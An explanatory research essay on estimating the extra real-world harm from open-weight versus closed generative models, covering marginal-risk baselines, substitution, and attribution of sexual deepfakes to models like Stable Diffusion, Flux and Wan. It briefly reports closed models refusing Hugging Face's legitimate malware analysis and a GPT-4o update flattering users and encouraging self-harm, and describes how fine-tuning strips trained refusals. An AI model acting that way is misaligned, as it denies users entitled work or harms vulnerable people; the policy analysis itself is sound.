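# Measuring the Real-World Harm Added by Open-Weight Generative Models Compared with Closed Ones

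## Open and closed models, and the harms attributed to them

A generative model is software that produces text, images, sound or video in response to a request. Its output depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that its developer sets by training the model on examples. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, while developers of closed models keep them on their own servers and let people use the model only through an app or an API (an interface through which other programs send requests). This choice determines how much a developer can do about misuse afterwards, and AI policy researchers disagree about how much harm follows from the choice.

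"Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source", though many people use the two interchangeably. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which comes with the information about training data that the usual definition of open source requires. Some also have licences that forbid certain uses. These distinctions matter little for the study of misuse, because a licence is unlikely to deter someone intent on fraud.

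### What a developer can and cannot control

Suppose someone asks a closed image service for a nude picture of a classmate. The request passes through the developer's servers, where a filter can block it before it reaches the model. The developer may also have trained the model to refuse, and a second filter can check the finished picture. The developer can log the exchange and close the account. If a fault emerges later, the developer can fix it for every user with one patch or, in a bad case, withdraw the model. OpenAI did roughly this in April 2025, when it returned GPT-4o to an earlier version after an update turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm. It has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI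 Model Risk Management*.

Attackers can still get past the safeguards on closed models. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review that experts from some thirty countries advise on, put skilled attackers' success rate at about half when they had ten attempts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Restrictions also block legitimate users. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, September 2026) describes how the model-sharing platform Hugging Face tried to use commercial American models to investigate a break-in, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

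A user who downloads a model decides which safeguards to keep. Filters are separate programs, so the user can leave them out. Trained refusals are part of the weights and take more work to remove, but the user can remove them by fine-tuning, the same method used to add them. Fine-tuning is further training on a comparatively small set of new examples, which changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour. A model learns most of what it knows in the first, long phase of training. Teaching it to refuse afterwards changes how it responds but leaves much of that knowledge in place, so a little contrary training can bring the unwanted behaviour back.

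Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous material, but others have reversed the effect with fewer than a hundred examples, according to Bengio and colleagues. Casper and colleagues know of no defence added after the main training that has withstood more than several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning in outside tests. Even if a model withstood thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome its defences. Leaving harmful material out of the training data seems to work better because there is less to recover, though it is more effective for whole technical fields than for simple tendencies such as toxic language.

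A model can be fine-tuned without changing its original weights. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a small add-on file that changes the model's output when a user loads the two together. LoRAs are inexpensive to make and easy to share. Hobbyists use them to give an image model a particular drawing style, but the same technique can train it to depict the face and body of a specific real person.

A developer also cannot recall a model after releasing its weights. A hosting site can delete its copy, which deters many casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep it, run it and share it.

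### Degrees of release

The second full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels of access to a model. A developer can keep the model entirely private, offer it through a single app, open an API, or let customers fine-tune it on the developer's own servers, where the developer can still inspect what they do. The other three levels make the model downloadable. The developer can release the weights alone, release them with code and data under a restrictive licence, or release everything without restriction.

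Openness also depends on when a developer releases a model and to whom. A developer can give a model to a small group of vetted testers first, watch for unexpected uses, and publish the weights later or never. Mozilla's ranking of leading models has a category for weights that a developer has promised but not yet released. Model families also shift between open and closed releases, in both directions. In October, Bartlett (2026) noted in *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers* that the French company Mistral let people download every earlier version of its Voxtral voice model but keeps Voxtral 3 on its own servers.

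Most people who use an open-weight model need never download it, because other companies run it for them and charge by use. This complicates measurement considerably. One such host, Fireworks, handles over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many models, were open-weight. Sometimes the developer is also the host. The voice company Fish Audio gives its models away and charges businesses for speed and reliability, according to *Fish Audio raises $52m to give voice AI away & charge enterprises* (Dina, 2026).

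The host of an open model can choose to do much of what the developer of a closed model can, but it cannot permanently shut anyone out of the model.

| Measure | Closed model | Open-weight model, run by a host | Open-weight model, run by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter requests and results | Developer can | Host can | User decides |
| Keep logs | Developer can | Host can | Only the user has any |
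| Ban a user | Developer can | Host can, but the user may go elsewhere | Nobody can |
| Fix a fault | Developer can, for everyone | Host can, for its own customers | Only if the user installs the fix |
| Withdraw the model | Developer can | Host can stop serving it; others may carry on | Nobody can |

"Open" describes what people can do with a model, but misuse of an open model may still go through a company's servers. A criminal who rents access to an open-weight model from a hosting company leaves a trail that they would not leave by running it on a graphics card at home.

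### Three kinds of harm

The harms that ordinary people already suffer from misuse of these models are mostly sexual imagery, voice-cloning fraud and written scams, though public debate also covers weapons and hacking.

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is sexual images or video of a real person, made or shared without that person's consent. With a generative model, someone can make it from an ordinary social media photograph. Nudification services (websites, apps and bots that turn such a photograph into a sexual image) let users do this without running a model themselves. The victims are overwhelmingly women and girls. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, cited by Bengio and colleagues, 2.2% said that someone had made such images of them, and schools have reported pupils doing it to their classmates. Where the person shown is a child, the result is child sexual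 abuse material (CSAM), which does harm even when everyone knows that a machine made it. The model makes the image, but the abuser uses other means to choose the victim, find the photograph, and spread the result or threaten to.

Voice-cloning fraud relies on software that imitates a person's voice from a recording. The fraudster calls pretending to be a relative in trouble or a company director who needs an urgent payment. Individuals have lost modest sums this way, and firms have lost millions. Criminals also use cloned voices to authorise bank transfers or persuade technical staff to reveal login details. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. Besides the cloning software, the caller needs a recording of the voice, a telephone number, a plausible emergency and an account ready to receive the money.

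Text and chat scams include phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, and long conversations in which a supposed lover or investment adviser wins the victim's trust. A language model can research a target, write the first message, translate it, and keep up the exchange with many people at once. It can also pass for a person, at least briefly. In another experiment, participants who chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for five minutes took its text for human writing 77% of the time. Scammers also need contact lists, accounts that platforms have not yet blocked, and a way to launder the proceeds. Writing the messages may cost less than the rest of the operation, since Bengio and colleagues observe that manipulative content in general often costs more to distribute than to produce.

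No one has good figures on how often any of the three harms occurs. Much of the evidence comes from databases of reported incidents, which grow when journalists pay more attention as well as when crime rises. Many victims of fraud or abuse also do not report it, out of embarrassment or fear.

### Where the two kinds of model stand in late 2026

The strongest publicly available models are closed, and the best open-weight models trail them by months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by taking an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests and looking back for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. By this measure, on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may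 have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true lag longer.

Other measurements give similar results. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reported that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May, slightly more than in October 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at six to seven months for hacking tasks. A comparison with private tests in *how far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although some of the difference could come from third-party hosts running the open models badly.

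These figures describe language models, and mostly large ones that need a data centre. Models that one person can run at home are weaker. The best score Mozilla found on a single graphics processor was 23 points below the top of its chosen index, compared with ten points below on a full server. In image generation, however, Martindale (2026) reports in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* that Alibaba's open-weight Qwen Image 2.1 runs on a gaming graphics card and beat a leading closed model from Google in Alibaba's own tests. An open-weight video model has reached the top three in a blind ranking by viewers, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). The gap between language models is therefore probably the wrong measure to use for sexual deepfakes.

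The gap in ability between open and closed models makes it hard to isolate the effect of openness. Scammers might prefer a closed model because its safeguards are weak or because it writes better, and they might prefer an open one because it is cheaper. A fair test of the effect of releasing the weights would compare models of equal ability, which the models on the market rarely allow. Harms also differ in how much ability they require. If a cloned voice already fools most listeners, improving it helps a fraudster little, so a lag of several months may hardly matter for that crime. The lag might still matter for a scam that depends on weeks of convincing conversation. Any estimate of marginal risk, meaning the harm expected with a release minus the harm expected in a stated alternative without it, has to take a position on how much ability the harm requires.

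### Who can see the misuse

Nobody keeps a central record of what people do with open-weight models. A hosting site can count downloads, but one download may serve a single student or thousands of customers of a nudification service, and nobody counts the copies shared elsewhere. Usage logs are scattered among the many companies that run the models. Developers can build marks into a model's output to show its origin, but a skilled user can remove them. Casper and colleagues list the difficulty of tracking the models' spread, use and impact among the main obstacles to managing their risks.

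Developers of closed models have records of which accounts they banned and what those accounts asked for, but outsiders see only what the developers choose to publish. Developers have more reason to publish cases in which their monitoring worked than estimates of what it missed. Several also compete with open-weight developers and would gain from rules that bind those rivals, while companies that make or host open models have the opposite interest. Individual disclosures may still be accurate, but a tally of published cases partly reflects who was looking and what they wanted to show. Victims and the police have less at stake in the debate over open models and know about the harm first hand, but they usually cannot tell from a picture, a recording of a call or a string of messages which model was used.

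## The comparison that defines marginal uplift

Even if investigators could trace every abusive picture and fraudulent call to a particular model, they would not know how much harm the model's release had added. Without that model, some of the people who misused it would have found another tool, and others would have given up. To measure the effect of a release, a researcher has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe directly.

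Early research on biological weapons shows why the comparison matters. In October 2023, researchers at MIT reported that a malicious user could get information from open language models that would help create a pandemic pathogen, and they recommended what amounted to a ban on open models. They did not check how much of the same information was already online. The research institute RAND and OpenAI each made that comparison soon afterwards and found that participants with a language model did not do significantly better than those with only the internet. Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) presents the episode as a cautionary tale. Models have improved greatly since then, so the RAND and OpenAI results may no longer hold, but a study without a comparison would have the same flaw today.

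### Six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), who drew this lesson, also proposed a standard six-step procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They adapted it from threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system, how, and what defences they would face. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that make or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, while many others came from universities and civil society groups.

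1. Threat identification. The analyst names the misuse, the way someone would carry it out, and the kind of person who would do it. "Cybersecurity" is too broad, because finding flaws in software and writing malware need separate analyses. A model that helps a lone hobbyist may add nothing for a state agency.
2. Existing risk. The analyst works out how much of this harm already happens without open models.
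3. Existing defences. These may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal, such as laws against distributing CSAM.
4. Evidence of marginal risk. The analyst looks for harm that open models add to the situation described so far. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds little. A model that someone can fine-tune to depict a particular woman adds something new, and a flood of AI-generated CSAM could overwhelm police who coped with the earlier volume.
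5. Ease of defending against new risk. Defenders can adapt too, sometimes with the help of the same models, so the first months after a release may be a poor guide to later ones.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions. The analyst states what the conclusion depends on, for instance how quickly models will improve or how readily criminals will adopt them.

For the fourth step, Kapoor and colleagues suggest comparing an open release with both a restricted release and the world as it stands. They warn against assuming that the restricted release would be safe.

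### Seven studies and two worked cases

Kapoor and colleagues then chose one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and rated how well it covered each step. The ratings for the fourth step were mostly poor.

| Misuse | Evidence of marginal risk | Reason for the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted phishing | Absent | No analysis of whether the emails would get past existing defences |
| Malware | Absent | No known incidents involving open models, and no comparison with closed models or the internet |
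| Disinformation | Absent | Evidence of cheaper writing, but not of the cost of distribution or the effect on readers |
| Biological weapons | Absent | No comparison with information on the internet |
| Voice-cloning scams | Partial | Some discussion of openness, but little comparison with closed models or other technology |
| NCII | Partial | Evidence that open models drove the growth of nudification services, but no comparison with closed models or Photoshop |
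| CSAM | Clearly addressed | Most AI-generated material traced to one family of open models, with an account of the new burdens on victims, moderators and police |

A mark of "absent" means that the study alone does not show an increase in risk, not that the risk is low. The phishing study showed that language models can produce personalised emails in bulk, but not that those emails reach more inboxes or that a closed model would have refused to write them. A closed model might not refuse, because a phishing email often reads like ordinary marketing and the danger lies in a link that the model never processes. However, the developer of a closed model might notice one account requesting thousands of such emails, so the comparison could still favour closed models. The voice cloning study dates from 2019, so its partial mark is based more on a forecast than on evidence of actual fraud.

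Only the CSAM study, which Thiel and two co-authors published in 2023, did well on every step. They found that less than 1% of the CSAM on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated, and that most computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model. They also described harms that occur even when no new child is abused to make the picture. For example, offenders can make new images of past victims, and police have to sort generated pictures from photographs of children who need rescuing. The study offers good evidence of a new harm and of the tool used to cause it, but Kapoor and colleagues don't credit it with estimating whether offenders would have managed without Stable Diffusion. They probably judged that offenders had few good alternatives, which was reasonable in 2023.

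The paper also works through two cases. One is software that finds security flaws automatically, where the authors judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. Attackers already had automated tools, the authors knew of no one who had successfully used an open model for this purpose, and the developer of a closed model would struggle to tell an attacker's request from a defender's. Defenders could also use the models to find and fix flaws first. The authors assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. Models have become far better at finding flaws since early 2024, so their judgment needs to be checked against new evidence.

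They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual imagery, finding considerable marginal risk. People were making such images with Photoshop long before open models, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older face-swapping methods to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open models let people fine-tune for one person's likeness, and once somebody shares the result, others can use it without technical skill. The authors also counted the ease of removing an open model's safeguards as part of the added risk.

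Defence also looked difficult because many of these image models run on a laptop or phone, and the authors thought it generally infeasible to stop them spreading. They put more hope in action against versions fine-tuned for abuse and against the sites that distribute the pictures. *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, an earlier brief from the same project, had made a similar argument about such choke points. The authors added that even if future models have strong safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already released. A new image model may therefore add little to a harm that open models as a group have greatly increased.

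### Marginal risk as a subtraction

The six steps tell an analyst what to examine but do not produce a number. For that, marginal risk needs a formula:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the weights − expected harm under the baseline

Expected harm is the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. Marginal risk is defined relative to a baseline, so "the marginal risk of this model" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the baseline.

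Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, break expected harm into three factors for each type of attack:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

They calculate this once with AI and once without, subtract, and add up the differences across types of attack. A release can raise any of the factors, for example by bringing in more fraudsters, making each call more convincing, or letting callers go after richer victims. It might also raise one factor while lowering another, as when it attracts many novices and most of them fail.

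The result should be in absolute units, such as dollars lost or people harmed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a release that doubles a rare crime may do less damage than one that makes a common crime slightly more frequent.

Numerical predictions also make mistakes easier to find. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly figures do not change, someone can go back and look for the error. A prediction of "significantly" more damage is much harder to refute. The paper also concedes that there is still little data on actual harm that can be linked directly to AI, so most estimates of this kind rely on expert judgement.

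### Three baselines, three answers

In a hypothetical world where a voice model's weights are public, fraudsters make 50,000 calls a year, counting those with and without cloned voices. Of these calls, 2% succeed, and the average victim loses $1,000, so the total loss is $1 million a year. The table compares this world with three others.

| Baseline | Calls | Success rate | Total loss | Loss added by the release |
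|---|---|---|---|---|
| No generative AI | 40,000 | 0.5% | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Same model kept closed, with no comparable open model | 45,000 | 1.2% | $540,000 | $460,000 |
| Comparable open models already available | 49,000 | 1.9% | $931,000 | $69,000 |

The model and the crimes are the same in every row, yet the largest answer is more than eleven times the smallest. Each answer is correct for a different purpose. Comparing the release with a world without generative AI shows how much the technology has worsened fraud. Comparing it with the same model behind an API isolates the effect of openness. A developer deciding whether to publish another model needs to know what it would add to those already in circulation.

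The baselines also affect one another. The row for the closed model is correct only if fraudsters whom the developer blocks have no equally good open model to turn to. If they have one, many will switch to it, and keeping this model closed will prevent much less than $460,000 of loss. An analyst who compares open with closed therefore has to say what else fraudsters could use if the model stayed closed.

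Official definitions sometimes combine these comparisons. *An Approach to Analysis of Marginal Risks and Benefits*, part of a 2024 report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, defines marginal risk as the additional risk of open weights compared with closed models "or from other technologies more generally", which covers at least two rows of the table. Companies also use different comparisons. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to a world without generative AI, according to Anterola and colleagues. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that Amazon compares its models with existing tools such as internet search, and that Microsoft includes open-weight models that are already available.

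*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use, and recommended that they always do so. The choice can also become self-serving over time. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that if developers judge each open release only against the last one, many small increases in risk can add up.

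Anterola and colleagues compare open and closed models using a multiplier. They set the AI-enabled harm from a model on a public API at 1 and express other forms of release relative to it. A model restricted to trusted customers scores below 1, and an open-weight model can score above 1. If the multiplier for open weights were 1.5, the open-weight release would cause 50% more harm than the API version. This multiplier is almost exactly the quantity at issue in the debate over open models. Anterola and colleagues describe their values as illustrative guesses and say their evidence is weakest on how much the conditions of release matter.

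### Ten thousand images

Suppose people make 10,000 abusive images with one open model in a year. Suppose also that without this model, they would have made 70% of the images with another open model and 10% with a closed service, and would not have made the remaining 20%. An investigator who traces the images would correctly attribute all 10,000 to the model, but its release added only 2,000 because people would have substituted other tools to make the rest.

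These percentages are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them.

| Situation | Made with another open model | Made with a closed service | Not made | Images added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 70% | 10% | 20% | 2,000 |
| Almost identical rivals | 95% | 3% | 2% | 200 |
| Rivals that are hard to use | 40% | 10% | 50% | 5,000 |
| First capable open model | 0% | 33% | 67% | About 6,700 |

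The last row describes a model with no open substitute. The calculation assumes that the 7,000 images that would have come from rival open models split as the other 3,000 did, with a third made on closed services and two thirds never made. The traced images still total 10,000, but the release added more than three times as many images as in the original example. If closed services had no effective safeguards, the number added would fall sharply, because most of those users would switch to them.

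The first model's continuing contribution to harm also shrinks once a rival of equal quality appears, because many of the first model's users could switch, even if they keep making the same number of images with it. The rival's arrival does not undo the harm the first model added earlier. Withdrawing the first model would not recreate the world in which the developer never released it, because people keep their copies.

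The original example can also mislead readers about the effect of open models as a group. If no open model had been available, the people who made the 7,000 images could not have switched to another one. Assuming they would divide as before, open models as a group account for about 6,700 of every 10,000 images, although each model alone accounts for only 2,000. Adding up the marginal figures for individual models would therefore badly understate their joint effect.

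Real substitution rates depend on what misusers know and how much trouble they will take. Williams and colleagues set out three conditions under which one company could weaken its safeguards without adding to misuse, because a competitor's equally capable model already has weak ones. Misusers would have to know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both together. Williams and colleagues doubt that the first two conditions always hold and think the third is unlikely. Switching from a closed app to an open model can be difficult for someone who lacks the right computer or has never installed a model. A pupil who wants an image to humiliate a classmate may give up, while a business selling such images almost certainly would not, and an average substitution rate would hide this difference.

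Even a perfect count of images misses part of the effect. If the 8,000 images that people would have made elsewhere had each done 10% less harm, perhaps because they were less realistic, the release would have added harm equivalent to another 800 images. Extra images also don't necessarily mean extra victims. The 2,000 extra images could show 2,000 people who would otherwise have escaped abuse, or people whom abusers would have targeted anyway.

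### What attribution can bound

Attribution can limit the estimate of how many images a release added, but only under two assumptions. Investigators must have found every image from the model, including those from fine-tuned versions, and the release must not have affected what people did with other tools. If 10,000 images are then attributed to the model, the release added at most 10,000, because all the others would have existed without it. It may have added none, if every user had a ready substitute. Only evidence about substitution can narrow this range.

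Neither assumption is safe. Investigators miss material that people keep in private chats or on their own computers, and if they have found only half the images, the upper limit doubles. A release can also affect harm that people do with other models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six leading developers mention judging risk relative to competitors in their published safety policies. A developer with such a policy might relax its safeguards after a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones, and an investigator would attribute the resulting misuse to the developer's model, not the rival's. Conversely, researchers may use an open model to build better detectors, which would reduce harm from every source.

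A model's share of the harm is even less informative than a count. If abusers switch from Photoshop to an open model, the model's share could rise from zero to 90% while the number of images stays the same. A low count from a thorough search is more useful because it rules out a large direct effect. Tracing also shows which sites, add-on files and payment services abusers rely on, and authorities can act on that information even if they don't know what would have happened without the model.

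### Skill, cost, scale and detection

Two releases could add the same total harm in different ways, and different defences would work against them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. It models nine kinds of cyberattack against a baseline with little or no AI. AI increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase across the set. The authors advise against relying on their exact figures. Their experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success. This makes the harm from scams and sexual imagery harder to estimate, because volume probably matters most there.

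Skill determines who can do the harm at all. A researcher can measure a model's effect on it by giving novices a task and recording how many finish and how long they take. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) similarly treats the chance of success as rising with the time a person invests, with or without an AI assistant. It also assumes a fixed number of attempts a year. For nudification, that assumption would leave out much of the harm, because an easy tool draws in people who would never have tried Photoshop. The effect on skill also varies with model size. The largest open-weight models need expensive computers and expertise to run, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect misuse of these models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups.

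Saving money on one part of an operation may make little difference to the whole. If writing messages accounts for 10% of the cost of running a scam, a model that writes them for free lets the scammer run about 11% more scams on the same budget. Kapoor and colleagues similarly criticized the disinformation study, which measured the savings on writing but not the cost of maintaining accounts and avoiding moderators.

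Better quality can also help an attacker only up to a point. Anterola and colleagues treat an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed, and multiply the probabilities of the steps. If a cloned voice already fools listeners 80% of the time, a perfect clone would raise the success rate of the whole attack by at most a quarter, as long as the other steps stayed the same. Better software could still increase harm by letting one person make many more calls.

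Detection needs its own measure because it affects both the harm and the evidence of it. Tse and colleagues note that when users of an open model remove the marks that show where its output came from, the content is harder for platforms to spot and for police to trace. Missing marks can also bias research, because investigators may identify output from closed services more easily and undercount the open models whose output is hardest to trace.

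### The burden of proof

A girl whose classmate has made a fake nude picture of her may be able to prove that the picture exists and that the classmate made it, but she cannot prove that the classmate would not have made it with some other program. A rule that required proof of marginal risk before anyone acted would leave people like her without protection when that evidence is missing. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also raises a moral objection, that "everyone else is doing it" is rarely an acceptable excuse for endangering people's lives.

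Kapoor and colleagues have told critics that "marginal" means additional, not small, and that they want the risk assessed before harm occurs. Consistent with that definition, they found a considerable marginal risk for sexual imagery. Their reply clarifies the term but only partly answers the objection. Their paper suggests that policymakers consider further intervention once there is less uncertainty and if the marginal risks prove large enough, which still leaves most of the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. The NTIA took a more neutral position. It concluded in 2024 that the evidence was too thin either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out ever doing so, and recommended that the government keep monitoring the evidence.

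Responsibility for harm need not depend on marginal uplift. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company could truthfully say that its own precautions would not have saved the worker, because the other four took none. Some courts would still hold all five liable. Williams and colleagues suggest that similar reasoning could apply when several models contribute to intimate images of one person. A developer might then owe that person compensation even if withholding its model would have changed nothing.

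## Tracing sexual deepfakes to the models that made them

Some researchers collect sexual deepfakes and use software to work out which model made them. Others count the models and LoRAs that people share for making such images. Both kinds of evidence point mainly to open-weight models, at least on the public sites where researchers can look.

### Forty-one days on 4chan

One board on the anonymous forum 4chan is used mainly to request and post AI-made sexual images of real people. A user typically posts an ordinary photograph of someone and asks for a nude version, and another user who has the software may reply with one. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) copied 41 days of the board's archived threads, from 27 January to 8 March 2026, and collected 80,366 posts with 49,874 image and video files.

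Many of the images were source photographs or memes, so Cui and colleagues filtered them in stages. One program discarded images without sexual content. A commercial detector from Hive AI then classified 13,539 images as wholly AI-generated. That detector often misses pictures in which someone has replaced only the clothing, so the researchers trained a second one to catch these "undress" images and found another 2,363. They didn't filter the 8,203 videos, because more than 98% of a random sample of 200 were AI-generated sexual content. This left 24,105 items in total.

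Hive's software also returns a list of models that may have made an image, ranked by confidence. Cui and colleagues assigned each wholly synthetic image to the model at the top of its list. For each video, they ran the software on five random frames and chose the model with the most votes. They left the undress images out of this step because the software often mistakes them for real photographs.

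| Material | Items | Attributed to | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly synthetic images | 13,539 | Stable Diffusion family 42.4%, Flux 15.3% | 42.3% |
| Videos | 8,203 | Wan 66.5%, HunyuanVideo 7.3% | 26.2% |
| Undress images | 2,363 | No attribution | 100% |

All four named families have open weights. If every label is right, they made about 58% of the full collection, including the undress images. Closed models made at most 42% of the wholly synthetic images and 26% of the videos, and probably much less, because the rest may include output from other open-weight models. Cui and colleagues saw only a few cases in the threads of people getting around the restrictions on general-purpose services, but this is weak evidence about the rest because posters don't always say what they used.

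The lengths of the videos are a rough check on the labels. Three quarters lasted between 5.06 and 8.06 seconds, and the sample settings for Wan 2.1, a version of Alibaba's video model, produce a 5.06-second clip. This is consistent with heavy use of Wan but doesn't prove it, because other video models also make short clips by default.

Even a correct label doesn't show where the model ran. Some of the Wan videos may have been made through a host or a nudification service that could have refused the request, so the share made with open-weight models is probably larger than the share that nobody could have blocked.

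The mix of models also depends on who the victim is. SDXL, a later member of the Stable Diffusion family, made 36.4% of the images of celebrities but only 18.2% of the images of other people. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the many LoRAs that hobbyists have made of famous women. There is usually no LoRA of someone who isn't famous, but some tools need only one photograph. Wan, which can animate a single picture, made 61.0% of the celebrity videos and 70.7% of the others.

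Non-celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets on the board, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Cui and colleagues see this as a shift towards abuse of ordinary people, made possible by easier tools. Part of the difference must come from where researchers looked, since one of the main sites in the earlier studies allowed only celebrities. Cui and colleagues' program for recognising celebrities was also right on only 88 of 100 test images.

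### How classifier errors change the shares

Cui and colleagues give no error rate for the step that names the model. They also report no minimum confidence for accepting the top name, so the software may have attributed images from an unfamiliar model to a familiar one that produces similar pictures. Voting over five frames helps correct random errors, but not cases where the software consistently mistakes one model for another, because all five frames come from the same source.

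If the error rates were known, correcting the shares would be simple. The videos labelled "Wan" consist of real Wan videos that the software recognised and other videos that it mislabelled:

measured share = true share × correct detection rate + (1 − true share) × false assignment rate

Rearranging gives:

true share = (measured share − false assignment rate) ÷ (correct detection rate − false assignment rate)

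Suppose the software recognises 85% of Wan videos and wrongly assigns 10% of the others to Wan (both rates are invented). Wan's actual share would then be (0.665 − 0.10) ÷ (0.85 − 0.10), or about 75%, rather than the measured 66.5%. Out of 1,000 videos, about 753 would be Wan's. The software would recognise 640 of them and wrongly add 25 from other models, giving the measured 665.

Errors can also make a model's share look larger than it is. If the software recognised 95% of Wan videos but wrongly assigned 30% of the others to Wan, the true share would be about 56%. This could happen if the software tended to label any short, realistic clip as Wan's.

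The table uses two invented pairs of error rates to show that the same rates affect large and small shares differently. It treats each model separately. A full correction would require the rate at which the software mistakes each model for each of the others.

| Model | Measured share | True share if 85% correct, 10% false | True share if 95% correct, 5% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan (videos) | 66.5% | 75% | 68% |
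| Stable Diffusion family (images) | 42.4% | 43% | 42% |
| Flux (images) | 15.3% | 7% | 11% |
| HunyuanVideo (videos) | 7.3% | Impossible | 3% |

Stable Diffusion's share barely changes, while the first pair of rates cuts Flux's by more than half. When a model is rarely used, the software can miss only a few of its videos but can wrongly assign it many made by other models. The first pair cannot be right for HunyuanVideo, because false assignments alone would give it more than the 7.3% the researchers measured. A model's measured share therefore limits how high its false assignment rate can be, provided the software does better than chance.

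Only some of these errors affect the comparison between open and closed models. If the software mistakes a Flux image for a Stable Diffusion one, the open-weight total stays the same, but if it mistakes an image from a closed service for a Stable Diffusion one, the total is too high. Researchers could measure how often the second error occurs by running the software on images of known origin, including images from closed services and from the fine-tuned models that people on the board use. Until someone does, it is safer to say that open-weight models made most of the attributed material than to rely on the exact percentages.

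### The supply of ready-made models

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted models instead of images. On Civitai, a site where hobbyists share image models and LoRAs, they found 34,439 files tagged "Celebrity", nearly all intended to produce realistic pictures of a particular person. Four fifths of the files were LoRAs. People downloaded the files 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Uploaders reported needing as few as 20 photographs of the person, and according to one tutorial, a powerful home graphics card could deliver results in 15 minutes.

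The researchers then manually examined 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 were for making deepfakes, and 96% of those depicted women. Deepfake versions made up 29% of the Flux versions and 7% of the Stable Diffusion versions. Nearly all the deepfake versions were on Civitai.

These figures show how easily people could get the tools, but they are much weaker evidence of how many abusive images people made. Hawkins and colleagues say that the sites' data cannot be used to count NCII. It is also unclear how many of the files people used to make sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the celebrity files "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but they had a reason to avoid explicit tags because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people.

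The monthly number of new celebrity files uploaded to Civitai jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, and reached almost 2,400 in December. If hobbyists had merely switched from Stable Diffusion to Flux, the total should have stayed about the same. The increase suggests that a better open model led people to make deepfake tools they would not otherwise have made, even though they already had an open alternative, but Civitai may have been growing anyway.

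A count of files can also misrepresent which models people use. Cui and colleagues followed links from the 4chan threads to 4,216 fine-tuned models. Flux was the base for 29.5% of these, nearly double its share of the images. Cui and colleagues concluded that the mix of base models was similar enough in the files and the images to confirm that people on the board were using the shared files. That is probably right, but the gap for Flux shows that a model's popularity with people who make LoRAs is a poor guide to how many images are made with it.

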